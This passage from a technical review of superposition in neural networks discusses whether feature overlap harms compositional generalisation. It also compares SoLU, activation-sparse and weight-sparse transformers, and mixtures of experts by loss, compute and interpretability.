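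The correlation of −0.855 applies to groups of questions, and individual answers are harder to predict. A more serious problem is that the measured directions came from whole prompts, which contain many features. The prompts about the author of *1984* and Orwell's birth year may have similar activations because both involve Orwell, even if every feature has its own orthogonal direction. The results show that models combine things less reliably when their activations are similar, and superposition is only one possible reason.

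Lu and colleagues also rank combinations within each model and deliberately avoid comparing interference values across models of different widths, so their results don't show that a model with less overlap generalizes better overall.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis about models that handle both images and text. If the same neuron responds to "red" and "square", a model might mistake a red circle for a green square. But a shared neuron need not cause interference, as the earlier example of rotated features showed.

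### The reply from compressed sensing

The trained linear readout caused the failure in the three-colour example; no information was lost. As long as at most two colours are present and none has a negative strength, each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture. A decoder that searches for that mixture can recover red and green even if they never appeared together in training.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about superposition in general. It distinguishes features that a layer represents linearly from features that a linear readout can recover. Mixing features in a narrow layer can turn a flat boundary between two classes into a curved one. A linear probe may approximate that boundary well on familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones.

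They tested this with simulated activations. Each input had k active features, with strengths chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed all d features into m dimensions. The task was to decide whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5, so guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. The first feature appeared only with features from one half of the list in training, and only with features from the other half in the test.

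For each input, one decoder searched for a sparse set of feature strengths that reproduced the activations. Given the true feature directions, it reached about 97 percent accuracy on the unseen combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Overlap had therefore not destroyed the information needed for these combinations.

The decoder also worked when it had to learn the directions from data, provided there were not too many features. With 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, it reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for a linear probe. In separate experiments with up to 500 features, the decoder reached 92 percent and the probe 83 percent. But with 10,000 features, the decoder no longer learned the directions well. The strengths it recovered had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones, and it was less accurate than the linear probe.

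Sparse autoencoders, which calculate all the strengths in one pass, did no better than linear probes. Running the search with an autoencoder's directions hardly helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that poorly learned directions were the main problem. A model may therefore still have the features even when these interpretability tools fail on new combinations.

They also tried the search on activations from two language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for a linear probe and 94.6 for a sparse autoencoder. These tests show that the method is practical at this scale. They don't show that it helps with unseen combinations in a real model, because no combinations of concepts were held out.

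### Whether networks can decode that well

The simulations counter the claim that overlap makes unseen combinations impossible to recover. They don't show that a language model recovers them, because the search they use may repeat its calculation hundreds of times for one input and is far more powerful than the readout in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

A deep network could spread the search over several layers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained to decode matched the search in 10 to 20 layers. Language models often have more layers than that, but they would have to do this decoding alongside their other computation. The decoding would also use parameters and arithmetic, which would offset some of the saving from a narrower layer.

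Lu and colleagues accept that, in theory, sparse features can be recovered from overlapping directions, but argue that language models do so imperfectly. Exact recovery assumes an ideal decoder and activations without noise. They prove that for linear decoding, small decoder errors can do more harm when the active features point in similar directions. For example, the sum of two orthogonal features at strength 1 has a length of 1.41, while the sum of two with a dot product of 0.8 has a length of 1.90, so the same error in the decoder's weights can do about a third more harm. This increase makes mistakes more likely, but it seems too small on its own to explain why composition fails.

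### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The disagreement is about whether overlap itself causes errors on unseen combinations or whether better decoding would remove them. Evidence that overlapping features fail more often cannot settle this, because they would do so under either explanation if the network decodes poorly.

Researchers could test the question in networks where they fix the feature directions in one layer and train only the layers after it. They would randomly choose some pairs of features to overlap and make others orthogonal, with every feature equally common. Both kinds of pair would appear only in the test data. The researchers would then vary the number of later layers and the number of features active at once.

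If poor decoding is the cause, additional layers should close the gap between overlapping and orthogonal pairs, as long as few features are active. If the gap remains in deep networks that have seen plenty of other combinations, training on familiar combinations does not teach the decoder to handle new ones, and orthogonal directions have an advantage. The experiment should also compare the narrow network with extra layers to a wider network that has orthogonal features and uses the same number of parameters and arithmetic operations. Without that comparison, the experiment could show that superposition is compatible with composition, but not that it is worth using.

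Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model. They would identify pairs of concepts that the model fails to combine, randomly select half of the pairs, and fine-tune the model with a penalty on the overlap between the two concepts' directions in each selected pair. The fine-tuning data would include every concept but none of the combinations. If accuracy improved only on the selected pairs, overlap probably caused the errors. If the directions moved apart but accuracy did not change, the angles that Lu and colleagues measured were probably a symptom of something else, such as shared content.

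## How models with less superposition perform

The practical claim is that networks trained by known methods need superposition to perform well. Researchers can test this by building language models whose features share neurons less and comparing them with ordinary models, but the results are hard to interpret. A sparser model may match an ordinary one in width, parameters or compute, but rarely in all three, and which model looks better can depend on which of these researchers match. Most studies also measure a proxy for superposition, such as how easily people can describe what a neuron responds to, because nobody can list all of a language model's features.

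A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. Every layer reads from one shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Most of the designs below change the MLP layers without widening the residual stream.

### Softmax linear units

The first serious attempt came from Anthropic, less than three months before *Toy Models of Superposition* and from many of the same people. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of the MLP layers with one that makes neurons compete:

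SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Each neuron keeps a share of its input, and the share grows steeply with the input's size. If four neurons receive 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps about 3.8. If they receive 1 each, each keeps 0.25. A feature spread over many neurons therefore comes out weak, which favors putting each feature on one neuron.

Used alone, the new function seemed to make neurons much easier to understand, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the largest models lost the most. The team then eliminated this loss in performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size, directly after the function. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the modified models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size and took less than 1 percent longer to train.

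Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted it as interpretable if a single description covered at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 percent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the 64-layer model.

The team came to suspect that this improvement had a drawback, because the LayerNorm had let superposition back in. A feature spread over many neurons comes out of the activation function as a faint pattern. If no neuron is strongly active, the LayerNorm amplifies the pattern, and later layers can use it. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", and found that after the LayerNorm its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The evaluators had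 looked only at strong activations, so their test could not detect this, and the team later lost confidence in the measure.

Elhage and colleagues regard the episode as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when features could not share neurons and recovered when they could again. The episode also fits the practical claim. But the team originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may also have helped performance recover. They did not measure superposition in either version of the model.

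### When the loss favors a mixed neuron

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because the layer never adds several features together, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this with a small example. A text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each determines a different next token. The layer has a single neuron, which is either on or off. It can respond to one feature or to two:

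| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, one third each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, half each | C or D, half each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Language models train on cross-entropy, which is lower for the mixed neuron. Under squared error the two solutions tie.

This is because the cross-entropy here equals the initial uncertainty about the next token minus the information in the neuron's state. An on-off neuron carries the most information if it is on half the time, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature carries little because it is nearly always off. But mixing features does not always give a lower loss. If A occurs 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron that responds to A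 and B.

The layer has merged A and B into one feature in the mixed neuron. This is not superposition, because no readout can separate them afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. I think the example supports a narrower conclusion.

In one example, a model has four features and only one neuron. If it had four neurons, with one active at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. A shortage of neurons can therefore cause mixing even where superposition is impossible, and sparse activations alone do not prevent it. A design that aims for one feature per neuron also needs many more neurons.

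### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

*Sparse Transformer* describes models that combine the two. They have five layers and were trained on short children's stories. In the main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight strongest activations for each token.

A separate language model scored 100 sampled neurons by writing a description of each one, then using the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Random guessing would score 0.5. The active examples included weaker activations as well as the strongest, so this is a better test than the one for softmax linear units.

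| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Active per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |

Adding neurons without the limit helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. The score is still a proxy, because a neuron that fits its description may share the described feature with other neurons.

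The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one, and therefore eight times as many MLP parameters, to reach the same loss. It also needed more arithmetic, because each layer must calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons before it can find the strongest eight. Even if the hardware skipped every inactive neuron after that, each sparse layer would need about 2.1 million multiplications per token, compared with 0.5 million for the dense layer. When both models had 8,192 neurons, the dense model had the lower loss. In these small models, letting neurons mix features made better use of both parameters and arithmetic.

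The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. The two layers are a small example of the hypothetical pair described in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a large sparse network and a compressed copy of it.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparse activations limit how many neurons respond at once, but each neuron can still read from the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense matrices and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.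 They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network, a mild limit that also helped.

The researchers measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task. A channel is one of the numbers in the residual stream or an attention layer. They froze everything else at its average activation and counted the remaining connections. The weight-sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with comparable loss on ordinary code.

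Some circuits are simple enough to follow completely. The circuit that closes strings, for example, has nine connections in total. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a "bracket detector" over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full sparse model did fail on such lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that the two kinds of model may solve the task in similar ways.

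Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its loss and its circuits improved. Kong and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they spread the same weights over more neurons in their classifiers. This counts against the idea that dense sharing makes the best use of a fixed number of parameters. However, a sparse model must also store the positions of its nonzero weights. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, not much less than the 16 bits often used to store the weight itself.

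Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Weight-sparse models make poor use of the faster units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the compute needed substantially. But they argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match one designed for dense models, because the wiring that routes each weight separately takes up space. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

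The method did not remove all mixing, either. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful whatever the design, or that the models may have been too narrow, since they had thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders use millions of directions. The first explanation would support the practical claim, while the second would make the remaining superposition another drawback of narrow models.

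### What small circuits can and cannot show

A small circuit is good evidence about a model only if the model uses it. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but also reports signs that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit take on any of their usual values instead of being frozen at their average.

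Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder latents. If so, a short list of neurons can account for a behavior even in an ordinary model, which presumably has a great deal of superposition.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights, so they did not have to choose tasks. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. The rule passed if the first recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and the second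 recovered at most 25 percent. Rules that covered more than half of the text did not count.

They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model of the same design that Drori had trained on simple stories, and a small ordinary language model, Pythia-70m. The table gives the percentage of each model's nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
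|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | About 1% | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | About 2% | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 100% | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 100% | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes them harder to describe, but the sparse models' weights were easier to describe even among weights with effects of similar size. Still, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The two story models have the same design but very different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison does not show which makes better use of a budget. It also does not measure superposition, since a weight can have a complicated role even if every feature has its own neuron.

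Larger weight-sparse models exist, but they are much less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters that predict proof steps in the language Lean. The researchers set between 25 and 90 percent of the weights to zero, so the sparsest model kept one weight in ten, or about 42 million. That fraction is a hundred times larger than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and predicting proof steps is a far narrower task than predicting general text.

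### Mixtures of experts

All these designs spend computation on neurons that are inactive on most inputs. A mixture of experts avoids much of this computation because a component called a router selects only a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token.

Elhage and colleagues predicted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that mixtures of experts would have less superposition than dense models. A dense network runs every neuron on every input, even though most features are absent. Superposition reduces this waste by letting several features share a neuron. Routing also reduces it, by skipping neurons the input doesn't need, such as neurons for German when the text is French, so superposition offers less additional benefit. In the extreme case, a model would compute only the active neurons. Splitting a shared neuron into one neuron per feature would then require no extra computation,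 except on inputs where several of those features occur together, and on those inputs the shared neuron would have suffered interference.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in toy models that compress and rebuild 100 features. Because the features are known, the researchers could measure superposition directly as the number of features per dimension. They compared a dense model with three mixture-of-experts models with the same total number of dimensions.

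| Model | Dimensions used per input | Weights in the main matrices | Weights including biases and router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 dimensions | 20 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 1 active | 5 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts of 2 dimensions, 2 active | 4 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts of 1 dimension, 5 active | 5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension. The mixture-of-experts models stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and those with more experts showed less superposition. This confirms the prediction for toy models.

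The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Whether that counts against the mixtures depends on how model size is measured. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the models as equal in total parameters, but that is true only of the main matrices. Each expert also has its own biases and the router has weights, so the mixture with 20 experts has almost three times as many parameters as the dense model, which may account for some of the narrowing. On the other hand, the dense model uses four or five times as many dimensions on each input.

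A second set of experiments used only two or three features and kept the number of active parameters equal instead, apart from the router. Adding experts then lowered the average loss. These toy models therefore benefit from superposition when parameters are limited and from routing to more specialized experts when computation is limited.

Routing cannot always remove superposition with a practical number of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts model could rebuild its input perfectly if it had one expert for every combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at once, that would take about 75 million experts. In practical models, each expert has to handle many combinations, so some superposition will usually remain.

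### Experts and dense layers in real language models

Mixtures of experts, a possible alternative to dense sharing, have become the dominant way to scale language models and already perform at the frontier. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether the neurons in these models represent fewer concepts each. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX commands and programming constructs, in 12 models. Each probe could use between 1 and 64 neurons. A concept that is spread out takes many neurons to detect, so if one neuron is enough, the concept probably has that neuron largely to itself.

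Most of the comparisons were between mixture-of-experts models and dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Probes on experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while probes on dense layers improved much more as they gained neurons. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also had more specialized neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent of its experts on each token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25 percent.

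The mixtures' greater total size might explain this, since more neurons offer more chances to find a good one. To check, Herbst and colleagues compared two related models with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMo-7B uses all its parameters on every token, while OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture, uses about 1 billion. The mixture's neurons were still more specialized, so total size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

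The method may nevertheless favor mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, the researchers chose the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of a mixture, and they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. The router had therefore already done part of the sorting, while a dense layer had to distinguish the concept from everything else in the text. This is defensible because an expert never has to deal with tokens it does not receive, but the results reflect the router and the neuron together.

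Single-neuron probes also cannot count features. A layer could have a dedicated neuron for each of 58 concepts and still represent thousands of others in superposition across its remaining neurons. Herbst and colleagues expect that some superposition remains, possibly between experts as well as within them. Their results show that capable models can work with less mixing of features in their MLP neurons, but not how much less or whether the remaining mixing is necessary.

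### The stream that every layer shares

Even a model with one feature per neuron could have superposition in its residual stream. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has 40,960 MLP neurons across five layers, all writing to a 256-dimensional stream, so their output directions cannot all be orthogonal. If the directions were random and of equal strength, the eight active neurons in one layer would produce a typical interference of √(8/256), or 0.18, on any other direction. After all five layers, the 40 contributions would produce about 0.40, not counting what the attention layers add. Training can choose directions that interfere less than random ones.

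Softmax linear units and mixtures of experts have the same limitation. Experts can keep their features separate internally, but they all read from and write to the same residual stream, which Herbst and colleagues did not probe. None of these studies measured how many features the stream holds, so they leave open whether a capable model can do without superposition there.

Overlap in the stream also creates accidental connections between neurons. If a neuron writes in a direction that overlaps with one that a later neuron reads, the two are effectively connected even if their features are unrelated. Researchers call these connections interference weights. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that weight sparsity is a simple way to avoid them, because each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels.

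Weight sparsity is therefore the one approach here that directly affects the residual stream. Gao and colleagues limited only what layers read from and write to the stream, but its activations became more concentrated in a few channels as the weights became sparser. For example, a single channel in the bracket circuit records how deeply a list is nested. This concentration suggests less mixing, though it is again an indirect measure.

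Giving each of the 40,960 neurons its own dimension would make the residual stream 160 times wider. The MLP matrices of an ordinary transformer with the same number of neurons would grow by the same factor, but a weight-sparse model could keep the same number of nonzero weights. Scattered weights waste compute, however, so Gao and colleagues are interested in mixtures of experts whose weights are also sparse. Routing would skip whole blocks of the network, which suits existing hardware, and sparse weights would keep features apart within the blocks that run.
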